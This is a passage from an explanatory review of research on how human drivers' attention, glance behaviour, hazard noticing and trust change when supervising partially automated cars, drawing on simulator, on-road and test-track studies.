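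McWilliams and Ward favour underload as the explanation, but they found little agreement among researchers about how it works. Of the 20 studies they reviewed, 11 mentioned mind wandering, passive fatigue or both, and researchers had used the same signs, such as slower responses and longer blinks, as evidence for each. Heart rate may help distinguish the two. Other research links mind wandering to a faster heart rate, but drivers' heart rates have often slowed during automated drives, which suggests passive fatigue.

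The accounts also overlap, because concentrating on a dull task takes effort and might exhaust even a person with very little to do. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) reports two experiments in which people tracked a target in a driving-based task for about 12 minutes while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Performance began to decline at different times on different measures, especially when signals came quickly. The results gave some support to both accounts and to a third, in which people withdraw effort because something else seems a better use of it.

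### Telling worse attention from greater caution

A falling detection rate can mean that a driver has become worse at recognising hazards or, as with the dashcam clips, only more reluctant to respond. The sensitivity measure *d′*, which is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), separates the two.

Suppose a driver reacts to 90% of hazards and 5% of harmless scenes at the start of a journey. *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 2.9. Later the driver reacts to 80% of hazards and 10% of harmless scenes. *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so *d′* has fallen to about 2.1. This means the driver has become worse at telling hazards from harmless scenes.

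Suppose instead that hits had fallen to 80% while false alarms fell to 2%. Then *d′* would still be about 2.9, and the driver would only have become more reluctant to react. A pedestrian is in the same danger either way, but supporters of the overload account consider a fall in sensitivity much better evidence of exhausted attention.

### Forty minutes of stopped cars

The most direct tests come from three simulator experiments by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton. In the first, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), 22 people sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the automation could not detect. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

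The second experiment (summarised by Rice University, 2019) tested whether harder monitoring makes the problem worse. Sixty drivers, aged about 20 on average, watched as the car drove itself along a straight rural road in fog at 97 km/h. At each junction, another car was stopped and visible for only a third of a second. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button for those and ignore the rest. Some drivers passed a stopped car every two seconds and others every four. The cars appeared on alternate sides of the road for half the drivers and on a random side for the other half.

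According to Rice Magazine, the best-performing group detected close to 88% of the hazards in the first ten minutes. Across the experiment as a whole, detection then fell, almost entirely between the first ten minutes and the second. Time had a substantial effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.15, which means it accounted for 15% of the variation not explained by the other factors. The timing of the fall resembles the early drop in Mackworth's results.

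Part of the fall in hits was probably due to drivers becoming more cautious about responding, since false alarms fell too. Drivers had practised for four minutes with feedback and with hazards almost twice as common, so they may have started the main drive too ready to press the button. Sensitivity also declined, which the practice session cannot easily explain, but this effect was smaller (partial eta squared of 0.06) than the growing reluctance to respond (0.17).

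The experiment only partly supports the overload account. Drivers detected fewer hazards when cars came more often (partial eta squared 0.22) and when the side was unpredictable (0.09), but a harder task usually produces more errors from the first minute, whatever causes the later decline. If overload causes that decline, detection should also fall faster when the task is harder, which is a more telling test. Detection fell by 20% in the hardest condition and 6% in the easiest, but the difference in decline was not statistically significant, perhaps because each condition had only 15 drivers. Drivers in the harder conditions also did not rate the work as more demanding, so people may not realise when monitoring has become too much for them.

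The task also kept drivers unusually busy. Those given the faster rate passed a junction about every 54 metres and judged 1,200 stopped cars in 40 minutes, 64 of them dangerous. That is more than anyone supervising a car on a motorway has to inspect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the strain of constant checking than about the boredom of waiting for a very rare failure.

The third experiment, reported in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024), gave the same kind of task to people who drove the simulated car themselves and to people who supervised it. The other two experiments lacked this comparison. Jalal Eddine and colleagues report that performance did not change over time in manual driving. Under automation, drivers raised more false alarms as time went on and became worse at telling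 hazards from harmless vehicles. It is not clear why false alarms rose, since they had held steady in the first experiment and fallen in the second. The decline in drivers' ability to tell hazards from harmless vehicles is the more consistent result.

Results from other simulator studies are less consistent. In one that McWilliams and Ward describe, when a parked van suddenly pulled out, people who had been supervising an automated car responded more slowly than people who had been driving. In another, 30 people faced two critical events per drive, and there was no significant difference between automated and manual driving. In two more, drivers were asked to look out for something already in the scene, either a particular billboard or red cars. Their responses did not slow significantly over the drive in either study, although other measures in both showed signs of declining vigilance.

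The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement arises largely because experimenters make people keep a long and pointless watch in the laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) replies that drivers in realistic automated-driving studies consistently get worse at detecting critical events. But most of that evidence comes from simulators, and only two of the 20 studies that McWilliams and Ward reviewed took place on a real road.

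### What happens on real roads

Researchers usually measure drivers' attention with the detection response task, because they cannot send a pedestrian in front of a real car to see whether the driver notices. A small motor buzzes against the driver's arm every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a switch attached to one finger as quickly as possible. One of the two road studies in McWilliams and Ward's review used this method with 22 people on hour-long highway drives. They responded more slowly when the car was partially automated than when they drove manually, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive.

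The largest of these road studies, *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), found hardly any difference between driving with and without partial automation. The University of Utah study, done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, tested 71 people aged 21 to 64. They drove up to four cars (a Cadillac CT6, a Nissan Rogue, a Tesla Model 3 and a Volvo XC90), and 48 people drove each one. Each person drove on two interstate highways, with and without partial automation, for about 20 minutes at a time. The researchers measured heart rate, brain activity and responses to the buzzes, and asked the drivers how they felt.

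With automation on, drivers responded to the buzzes slightly more slowly and missed slightly more of them. The Utah researchers took this as a sign that drivers were paying more attention to the road and had less to spare for the buzzes. Brain recordings were consistent with this interpretation, since a rhythm called alpha, which strengthens when attention lapses, was slightly weaker under automation. The differences were tiny, with automation accounting for at most 2.7% of the variation in any measure.

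Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, analysed heart rate and reaction times from what appear to be the same 71 drivers and found no significant difference between the two modes. They also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data. On each measure, it favoured the model that left out automation by more than 100 to one. This is much stronger evidence of no difference than a non-significant result alone, but it concerns average performance over a drive, which can hide a driver who starts off very alert and then fades.

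Francesco Biondi and colleagues looked for declining attention in a 2023 study of the same four car models. They divided each drive into eight periods and found that drivers' responses to the buzzes slowed over time both with and without automation, but slowed more with it. They interpreted this as a larger vigilance decrement under automation. Jalal Eddine and colleagues treat the study as an on-road replication of Greenlee's simulator result.

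A slower press of the switch can mean that a driver is concentrating harder on the road or is less alert. The Utah researchers chose the first explanation and Biondi's group the second. The alpha recordings favour the Utah explanation for the drive as a whole, but it fits the change over time less well, because drivers would have had to concentrate harder and harder on a car that was working without trouble. Pressing a switch about 300 times in 20 minutes is also tedious, so boredom with the buzzes may explain some of the slowing. It would not explain why responses slowed more under automation, unless supervising made the buzzes more boring too.

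Attention can also wear down in manual driving. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024), in *Using the ISO detection response task to measure the cognitive load*, examined manual drives by 71 people in the same four models on the same two highways. Response times grew by about 7 milliseconds per period on the straighter highway and 11 on the winding one. Over eight periods, that adds up to roughly 50 to 75 milliseconds, compared with average response times of 476 and 498. At 50 km/h, a car travels about a metre or less in that time. Lohani and colleagues, by contrast, reported that time explained no significant variation in their data, perhaps because they divided up the drives differently.

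Drivers' slower responses in the Volvo may have little to do with its automation. In the 2023 study, drivers responded most slowly in that car, and Biondi's group attributed the differences between cars to the design of their displays and controls. But in the 2024 results, drivers were also 40 to 50 milliseconds slower in the Volvo when they drove it manually with every assistance system switched off.

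Evidence from longer drives is inconclusive. In *Human Factors Assessment of On-Road L2 Driving*, Biondi and Jajo had 30 people drive a Tesla Model 3 on an Ontario highway for about 40 minutes with automation and about 40 minutes without it. Automation did not change their mental workload, but they looked away from the road more when using it.

### Why the road results are weaker

The simulator experiments measured whether people noticed a hazard, while most of the road studies measured how fast they responded to a buzz on the arm. A driver could respond promptly while thinking about something else, or slowly while watching a cyclist. The buzzing may also help keep drivers alert. McWilliams and Ward suggest that detection tasks in general may do this, although other researchers argue that such tasks don't affect the driver. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between classic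 vigilance tasks and those used in driving research, and major differences in instructions and conditions between simulators and roads.

Duration probably explains less than it seems to. If supervisors' attention declined as it does in the laboratory, most of the decline would appear within 15 minutes, and the Utah drives were longer than that. Supervising a car on a real highway at 100 km/h may hold people's attention better than watching a foggy screen, because a mistake could kill them.

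The Utah drivers also had good reasons to stay alert. None had used partial automation before, all had received training, and a researcher sat beside them throughout. They could not use their phones. They found the automated drives more exciting and more nerve-racking than manual ones. More than 80% said they would not feel comfortable using the system without monitoring it closely, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's 2020 summary.

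Owners may lose that caution. In a 2019 study cited by Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute proposed that drivers start in a novelty phase, when they experiment and stay alert, and move to an experienced phase, when they rely on the system too much. People who borrowed a car with driver assistance for a month remained vigilant while using it, but people who owned their cars were more likely to do something distracting when the assistance was on. The comparison is only suggestive, because most of the cars automated either steering or speed but not both, and drivers choose when to switch assistance on. Still, the Utah drivers, who had never used the technology, may have been more attentive than experienced users would be. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) later published a study of drivers with several weeks of practice.

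## What do drivers look at and notice when the car steers itself?

In footage from cameras inside cars on ordinary roads, drivers tend to look away from the road more when the car steers itself, and some of those looks last much longer. But people can look straight at something and miss it, so two experiments have tested what supervising drivers remember seeing. One used billboards in a simulator, and the other used a large pink teddy bear on a motorway.

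### Longer looks away from the road

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed where drivers looked around 290 non-emergency moments when they chose to switch off Tesla's Autopilot, a partial automation system, on a highway. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than with it off. They checked mirrors and other driving-related places less often, and most of their glances away went down or to the centre of the dashboard, where the touchscreen is. Of these downward and central glances, 22% lasted more than two seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 56 metres in two seconds. When drivers looked back at the road, they kept their eyes there for about as long as in manual driving.

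Jalal Eddine and colleagues report that the drivers in their study looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time with Autopilot on. Drivers may pay more attention than usual when they are about to take back control, so these figures might understate how much they look away at other times.

The change seems to begin as soon as the car takes over. For a companion paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, researchers coded video of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to see whether drivers supervise less the longer Autopilot stays on. Glances down and to the centre screen increased immediately after the owners switched it on, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. A vigilance decrement takes minutes to develop, so it cannot explain a change this quick; the owners had apparently decided instead that they could look elsewhere.

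Averages can hide the longest and most dangerous glances away from the road. In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, Gaspar and Carney (2019) filmed ten people commuting in a Tesla Model S for a week. Partial automation did not change the average total time drivers looked away, but it lengthened their longest single glances and longest clusters of glances. In a 2021 study of 19 drivers, Noble and colleagues found that automation increased the number of glances away, the total time away and the longest single glance, but not the average length of a glance.

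Two drivers can look away for the same total time and face very different risks. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at a random moment, and the driver must look back within 1.5 seconds to have a chance of stopping. The driver will be too late if the pedestrian steps out more than 1.5 seconds before the glance away ends. A driver who takes twelve one-second glances away every minute always looks back in time. A driver who takes three four-second glances also spends 12 seconds a minute looking away, but will be too late if the pedestrian steps out during the first 2.5 seconds of any glance, a total of 7.5 seconds a minute. This assumes that both drivers spot the pedestrian as soon as they look back, which they may not.

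Vasta and Biondi (2025) confirmed the general pattern in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, which combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Nineteen of the studies were on real roads and 22 were in simulators. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road, and to do something unrelated to driving, when partial automation was on. Their mental workload did not differ significantly between driving with automation on and off.

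### Does automation cause the distraction?

Drivers usually choose when to switch on automation, which makes footage of everyday driving hard to interpret. If they both turn it on and pick up their phones when the road is easy, phone use will be higher under automation even if automation doesn't encourage it.

A University of Utah study, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), tested this possibility. The researchers lent cars with partial automation to 30 commuters who had never used it. The commuters drove one of five models (two Teslas, a Cadillac, a Nissan or a Volvo) to and from work for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen day a week, they had to drive without automation. The researchers then compared three kinds of highway driving: automated driving, manual driving by choice, and manual driving on the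 assigned days. To avoid bias, the people who coded the video covered the part of the screen that showed whether automation was on.

Drivers texted more and did more side tasks overall with automation on than when they chose to drive manually. But with automation on, they did not text significantly more or do more side tasks overall than on days when they were assigned to drive manually, though they did listen to the radio more. They used automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder, which supports the idea that easy driving conditions encourage both automation use and distraction.

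This is a serious problem for studies that compare automation only with the times when drivers chose not to use it. But choice cannot explain everything, because Biondi and Jajo's Tesla drivers did not choose when to use automation and still looked away more with it on, mainly at the touchscreen. The Utah coders recorded activities, not every glance, so they could have missed a similar change. The Utah participants also knew that a camera was filming them, and may have behaved better because of it.

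### What regular users say they do

Regular users report much larger differences than the Utah cameras recorded. In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, surveyed 604 people who regularly used General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports how often the drivers said they did various things with the system on and with it off. The table gives the percentage who said they did each at least sometimes.

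| Activity | Super Cruise: on / off | ProPILOT Assist: on / off | Autopilot: on / off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Texting | 49 / 14 | 19 / 10 | 44 / 18 |
| Watching videos | 5 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 20 / 8 |
| Looking at scenery | 61 / 22 | 49 / 36 | 63 / 37 |
| Looking away from the road for more than a few seconds | 54 / 12 | 22 / 10 | 44 / 19 |

All three systems need a driver who watches the road to be safe, but many of these drivers thought they could safely look away. Among Super Cruise users, 76% said it was safe to look away for more than a few seconds with the system on, compared with 9% with it off. The figures were 36% and 4% for Autopilot, and 27% and 5% for ProPILOT Assist. Asked about comfort rather than safety, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable letting the car drive without having to watch the road.

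Almost half of the Autopilot users and about a quarter of each of the other groups said their car had done something unexpected that required them to intervene. Of these drivers, 9% to 16%, depending on the system, said they were doing something that took their eyes off the road when it happened.

The survey cannot show which system makes drivers behave worst. Super Cruise users were older on average and Autopilot users younger, and people choose their cars for many reasons. Nine in ten Super Cruise users answered by phone, while two-thirds of Autopilot users answered online, where it may be easier to admit to watching a video. Autopilot users were also more likely to report an increase in some risky activities when asked directly whether they did them more often with the system on. The "on" and "off" answers may also describe different roads, as in the Utah study. Even so, the survey shows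 that many regular users think they can safely stop watching the road, which helps explain why drivers look away so soon after switching the system on.

### Remembering the billboards

A driver who looks away may be staring into space or taking in something else. Jalal Eddine and colleagues tried to find out which by testing drivers' memory of billboards. Their participants, 27 students and research staff with an average age of 26, drove a simulator along a straight two-lane highway at 100 km/h. Each person wore an eye tracker and did one drive manually and one with partial automation, in an order that varied between people. They report that each drive took about ten minutes, although the 33.5-kilometre route would take 20 minutes at that speed.

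Ten billboards stood beside the road on each drive, about three kilometres apart, and each showed the logo of a well-known brand such as Starbucks or Ford. Nobody told the drivers to expect a memory test. After both drives, they saw 35 logos one at a time, 20 they had passed and 15 they had not, and said whether each had been on the road. The method came from the phone experiment in which a conversation roughly halved people's recognition of billboards they had looked at.

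Drivers recognised more billboards from the automated drive than from the manual drive, on average 6.0 of ten compared with 4.4. They also looked at more during the automated drive, 5.8 of ten compared with 4.2. They recognised about 70% of the billboards they had looked at in the automated drive and 51% in the manual one. False recognition was rare, since drivers correctly rejected 91% of the new logos.

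The share of looking time spent on the road and mirrors fell from 65% to 42%. Jalal Eddine and colleagues concluded that drivers who look away under automation do take in some of what they see, and may be actively attending to distractions. That could be worse than gazing around without taking anything in, because drivers must then switch their attention back before they can take control. This result does not fit a simple account in which automation leaves drivers blind to their surroundings.

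But some or all of the drivers' better memory in the automated drive might come from looking at the billboards for longer, rather than processing them more deeply. On average, they spent about 1.1 seconds on each billboard they looked at in the automated drive and about 0.8 seconds in the manual one, and people usually remember things better when they look at them for longer. Looking time could not explain the difference in memory in the phone experiment, because it was the same with and without the conversation.

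People may have recognised some billboards from the edge of their vision. In each drive, they recognised roughly two that the eye tracker had not recorded them looking at, far more than the false recognitions would predict. They could have read a large logo without looking directly at it, or looked for less than 150 milliseconds, which the software did not count.

The billboards also explain very little of the drop in attention to the road. Drivers looked at them for a total of about six seconds during the automated drive and three seconds during the manual one. Each of the ten billboards was visible for 18 seconds, over the last half kilometre before the car reached it, for a total of three minutes. Even if the 65% and 42% refer only to those three minutes, drivers spent about 41 fewer seconds looking at the road and mirrors under automation, and only three of those seconds went to billboards.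 The memory test therefore covered only a small part of what drivers looked at instead of the road. The paper does not report where the rest of the time went, but drivers may have been looking at the dashboard, the scenery or nothing in particular.

Jalal Eddine and colleagues suggest that automation made driving less demanding, which left drivers with spare attention for distractions. They cite other laboratory research in which people doing an easy task were more easily distracted by irrelevant images. On a scale from 1 to 21, their drivers rated the mental demand of manual driving at 19.3 and automated driving at 10.3. The first figure is surprisingly high for a straight road with no traffic ahead, and the paper's confidence interval for the drop, 1.5 to 3.0, excludes the nine-point difference between these averages. Across studies, Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in workload.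 Spare attention is a plausible explanation, but this experiment is not strong evidence for it.

Changes during the drive were small. Under automation, drivers looked at 2.7 of the first three billboards and 2.1 of the last three, but they remembered the ones they had looked at equally well in both sets. In manual driving, they looked at as many billboards late in the drive as early on but remembered fewer of them, perhaps because the empty road had become monotonous. The figures for the automated drive are hard to reconcile with the total of 5.8, because they imply that drivers looked at only one of the four billboards in the middle.

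The experiment did not test whether any of this made driving more dangerous, because no hazard appeared and the automation never failed. A driver who spends six seconds of a long, empty drive reading billboards may still respond well to a person in the road.

### A pink bear on the motorway

IIHS researchers Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2022) adapted the gorilla experiment for a real road in *Bears in our midst*. People drove a Mercedes-Benz C300 for an hour, some with partial automation on and some with it off. Three times during the drive, another car overtook them with an oversized pink teddy bear on its back. Much of the detail about the method and results comes from the study's 2021 preprint, which has the same title and lead authors.

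The bear wore a high-visibility jacket. Each time its car overtook a participant, the car stayed two or three car lengths ahead for about 30 seconds, then dropped back out of sight. Participants drove alone on Interstate 70 in Maryland, where the speed limit was 70 miles per hour (113 km/h), in clear weather and light traffic. After the drive, a researcher asked whether they had seen anything odd about the vehicles in front of them. If they did not mention the bear, the researcher asked more specifically about the backs of vehicles. Participants who remembered the bear then said how many times they had seen it.

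A companion paper, *Teddy bears and driving automation* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2021), describes this as a test of inattentional blindness. It meets the standards for one better than most driving studies do, because drivers don't expect a pink bear on a motorway, they can drive well without noticing it, and the researchers asked them directly whether they had seen it.

Of the 31 drivers, 23 remembered the bear, but only seven of them knew that it had appeared three times. The remaining eight drivers did not remember it, even though it had been in plain view for about a minute and a half in total.

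Recall differed between groups:

- Ten drivers who were new to partial automation drove with the system off. Most remembered the bear.
- Ten more new users drove with the system on. They did worst.
- Eleven drivers who regularly used partial automation in their own cars drove with the system on. Almost all remembered the bear, and they were also the most likely to know how often it had appeared.

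The preprint shows the number for each group only in a chart. The car-buying guide Kelley Blue Book quotes IIHS as saying that more than twice as many new users with the system on failed to remember the bear as in the other groups. These descriptions and the total of eight imply that five or six of the ten new users with the system on missed the bear, compared with one or two of the ten with it off and one of the 11 experienced users.

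These groups are too small to support firm conclusions, and the apparent disadvantage for new users could be chance. If six new users missed the bear with the system on and one missed it with the system off, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.06. If the numbers were five and two, it gives 0.35. Both are above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

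The researchers also excluded 12 of the 43 people they recruited, including five who had often switched the system off when they were supposed to leave it on. The groups that used automation were therefore more likely to lose people who were uneasy about it, and those people may have been unusually watchful.

### Where the drivers who noticed were looking

Drivers who remembered the bear looked around more widely, even when it was not there. At those times, drivers who remembered the bear and correctly counted its appearances spent 6.2% of their time looking to the sides and the outer part of the road ahead. Those who remembered the bear but not the count spent 5.4%, and those who missed the bear spent 3.5%. The gap was larger while the bear was in view, when drivers who counted correctly spent 12.7% and those who missed it spent 5.7%. That comparison is less informative, because a driver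 who notices something odd in the next lane will naturally look at it.

Drivers who missed the bear spent 76.5% of their time looking ahead while it was in view, compared with 69.7% for those who remembered everything. "Ahead" here means the researchers' "forward centre" zone, which ran from the rearview mirror across to the driver's left. The bear's car passed on the left before it settled in front, so these drivers were often looking in roughly the right direction. However, the researchers judged gaze from video of the driver's face, which cannot show whether the eyes landed on the bear.

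Glance patterns are another sign that some drivers may have looked without noticing. Vasta and Biondi's summary of the study lists no difference in these patterns between new users with automation on and those with it off, even though the first group seemed to remember the bear less often. With ten people in each group, only a large difference would show up. Still, if the drop in recall was real, it may have had more to do with what drivers were thinking about than with where they were looking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that new users used much of their attention to watch how the car steered and kept its distance, leaving less for other traffic.

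In the published article, Mueller and colleagues report that drivers who remembered the bear better also said their minds had wandered more often, the opposite of what one would expect. Earlier research cited in the preprint found that drivers look more narrowly ahead when their minds wander, but the drivers who remembered the bear looked around more widely.

One possible explanation is that both measures depend on memory. Drivers reported the bear and their wandering thoughts after an hour on the road, so those who remember more of a drive may report more of both. Or drivers with attention to spare may have used some of it to look around and some to daydream. People may also fail to realise that their minds have wandered, so a driver who reported few wandering thoughts was not necessarily concentrating. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it does not show that daydreaming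 helps drivers notice things.

The main result also depends on drivers' memory. The first bear could have appeared most of an hour before the questions, so some drivers may have noticed it and then forgotten. Forgetting seems less likely for something so strange than for a brand logo, especially after three appearances, but the researchers did not ask anyone during the drive.

### Does experience help?

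The experienced users remembered the bear best, but the study had no group of experienced users who drove with the system off, so it cannot show that automation helped them. They might have noticed the bear just as often without it. The study also cannot show that practice with the system made them more observant, because people who buy cars with these systems and use them about four days a week may differ from other drivers in many ways.

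Longer studies suggest that experience can also make drivers less attentive. At the start of the Utah project, Strayer and colleagues measured how quickly drivers responded to a buzzer while on the road. Drivers responded more slowly with automation on, which the researchers again took to mean that the drivers were concentrating harder on driving. After six to eight weeks of commuting, drivers using automation responded faster than before on the simpler highway, and the researchers concluded that the drivers were now paying less attention to driving there.

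Practice with the buzzer probably does not explain the faster responses, because responses in manual driving did not speed up in the same way. But drivers may also have needed less effort to supervise a familiar car. Brain recordings showed no sign of reduced attention or workload, so the evidence for a decline depends on one interpretation of the buzzer responses.

The cameras recorded a clearer change in behaviour. Over the weeks, drivers triggered more warnings from the automation, usually for not holding the wheel firmly enough or, in the Cadillac, for not watching the road. They also did more side tasks and used their phones more often. This increase was similar with automation on and off, so drivers may simply have become more relaxed in a borrowed car. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, which could explain most of its apparent growth. In surveys, drivers said they had grown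 more comfortable letting their minds wander under automation.

IIHS reported a similar pattern in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), based on ten people driving a Volvo S90. It later found errors in how its staff had coded the video, recoded all the Volvo footage and corrected the results. A four-week study of ten drivers by Reagan and colleagues (2021), summarised by Vasta and Biondi, found no overall difference in side tasks between manual and automated driving, but drivers handled their phones more under automation later in the study. Another month-long study, reported in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), found that drivers were much more likely to check phones, eat or do similar things with Volvo's system on than without it.

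The bear study and these longer studies may not conflict. A driver who understands the system may need less effort to supervise it, and can use the spare attention to watch traffic or read messages. The engineer Mica Endsley reported both effects after driving a Tesla Model S for six months. According to Mueller and colleagues, she felt more aware of the road with Autopilot on, but also called the system an "enabler" of poor behaviour at the wheel. This was one person's account of her own driving. Participants in the bear study knew that four cameras were recording them during a single hour-long drive, which probably gave them more reason to keep any spare attention on the road than an owner has on the way home from work.

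### From billboards and bears to pedestrians

Neither experiment shows how often a supervising driver would miss a pedestrian. The billboards and the bear were harmless, and the billboards stood beside an empty road. The bear travelled in the same direction as the driver for half a minute at a time, and a driver who noticed it after 20 seconds still counted as having noticed it. A person who steps off a kerb may leave the driver two or three seconds to respond.

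Other differences could make a pedestrian easier to notice than the bear. A person entering the road is a danger, and drivers look for danger. That may be why people in the photograph experiment by Pammer and colleagues missed a running child much less often than someone standing still. A car with a toy on its back is no more dangerous than any other car, so a driver has little reason to examine it. So although 26% of drivers missed the bear, the share who would miss a person could be higher or lower.

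Drivers can look around freely on a quiet, straight motorway because little there demands attention. A city street has junctions, parked vehicles, cyclists and signs, and supervising a car there may leave no attention to spare. The Utah drivers used automation less when conditions became demanding. Most of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users who were comfortable not watching the road said they felt that way in free-flowing motorway traffic. But 43% of those Autopilot users, and about a fifth of those who used the other two systems, said they were also comfortable not watching on slow local roads, where pedestrians are much more common.

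A few simulator studies have measured whether supervising drivers look towards places where a hazard might develop. Among those that Vasta and Biondi summarise, Samuel and colleagues (2020) found no difference between automated and manual driving in how well groups of drivers aged 18 to 25 anticipated hazards with their eyes. He and colleagues (2022) found that people supervising automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at cues to what other traffic was about to do, but also more time looking at an unrelated task. Automation does not always draw drivers' eyes away from potential danger, at least during 12- or 20-minute laboratory drives. But these studies measured where people looked, and a driver can look towards a crossing in good time and still fail to notice the person standing there.

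## Can a driver see a hazard and still fail to act?

A driver can notice a hazard in good time and then wait for the car to brake when it won't. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars had people supervise a car that drove itself almost faultlessly for half an hour and then headed straight for an object in its lane. Of the 76 people who had to step in, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

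### Half an hour behind a robot car

The participants were Volvo employees who did not develop automation or work as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg and followed another XC90, which a robot drove at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic. The researchers said they wanted to learn about the experience of autonomous driving. They told participants to supervise the car at all times and allowed them to steer or brake whenever they wanted. Two staff members rode along, one as a safety driver.

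After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable "balloon" car or a full garbage bag. The object was then about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead of the driver. Drivers could also have seen it earlier, when it came into view about 200 metres ahead as they rounded a curve, before the lead car hid it again. Using the same assumptions as for the shopping street, a driver at 70 km/h needs about 57 metres to stop, so anyone who hesitated had to steer to avoid the object.

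In the first experiment, 30 people read that the car could drive itself for the whole route but that they should supervise it anyway. They received no reminders to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the balloon car appeared. Nobody crashed, because the researchers had programmed the car to brake by itself in this experiment. Only one driver began steering before it braked. Sixteen neither acted nor felt any impulse to, and the most common reason they gave was that they trusted the car.

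The other 76 participants got more help, but their car neither braked for the object nor warned them about it. Sixteen read a two-page manual that explained the car's limits. The remaining 60 had half an hour of training, where they learned that the car would not detect objects in the road. Most of them trained in a classroom days before the drive. All 76 received attention reminders if they looked away too much, and half of the trained group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

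| Instructions | Reminders | Object | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Manual | Watch the road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Watch the road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Watch the road | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

The differences between these groups were not statistically significant. The overall rate is also uncertain, since 21 crashes among 76 drivers is consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 39%.

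The reminders did get drivers to look at the road more. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, drivers who got reminders looked at the road ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers in the first experiment.

The 16 drivers with the manual had already seen the car make a mistake halfway through the drive, when it drifted into the next lane. Six of them let it drift for 8 to 18 seconds. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Trust may recover quickly after a failure. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a simulator study of Level 3 automation, found that participants' trust fell as soon as the automation failed and later recovered fully.

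### Surprise first, then a delay

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the videos of the 76 drivers and timed each driver's first visible sign of surprise, first touch of the wheel, first steering movement and first use of the brake. A sign of surprise could be a change of expression, a fixed gaze or a craned neck.

Drivers who crashed were generally slower to show surprise, touch the wheel and steer than those who avoided the object. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never started to steer, and none braked. All 55 drivers who avoided the object started steering at least a second before they reached it, and only six of them braked.

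After the drive, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle the object. Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in the middle crashed.

High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before they reached the object. This was several seconds before the lead car swerved, so many of them had probably reacted to the early glimpse. But low-trust drivers started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the object and high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h.

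Drivers rated their trust in the car after the event. A driver who has just hit something without touching the wheel may explain it by saying that they trusted the car, even if they did not feel that trust at the time. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association and do not claim that trust caused the crashes.

Interviews with the drivers fit the same pattern. Pär Gustavsson and colleagues analysed them in 2018, and Pipkorn and colleagues summarise the results. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, even though the researchers had told them about its limits. About 77% said they had realised too late that they needed to act, or had never realised it. One driver had been about to steer around the bag but held back, thinking the car would do it.

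It is less clear what the drivers who avoided the object expected. The 2021 paper says that 74% of them expected the car to act or were unsure. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) says instead that they were unsure or did *not* expect it to act. If the 2021 paper is right, many drivers expected the car to act and still avoided the object. Some probably did, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided it. A wrong expectation seems to make a crash more likely but not inevitable.

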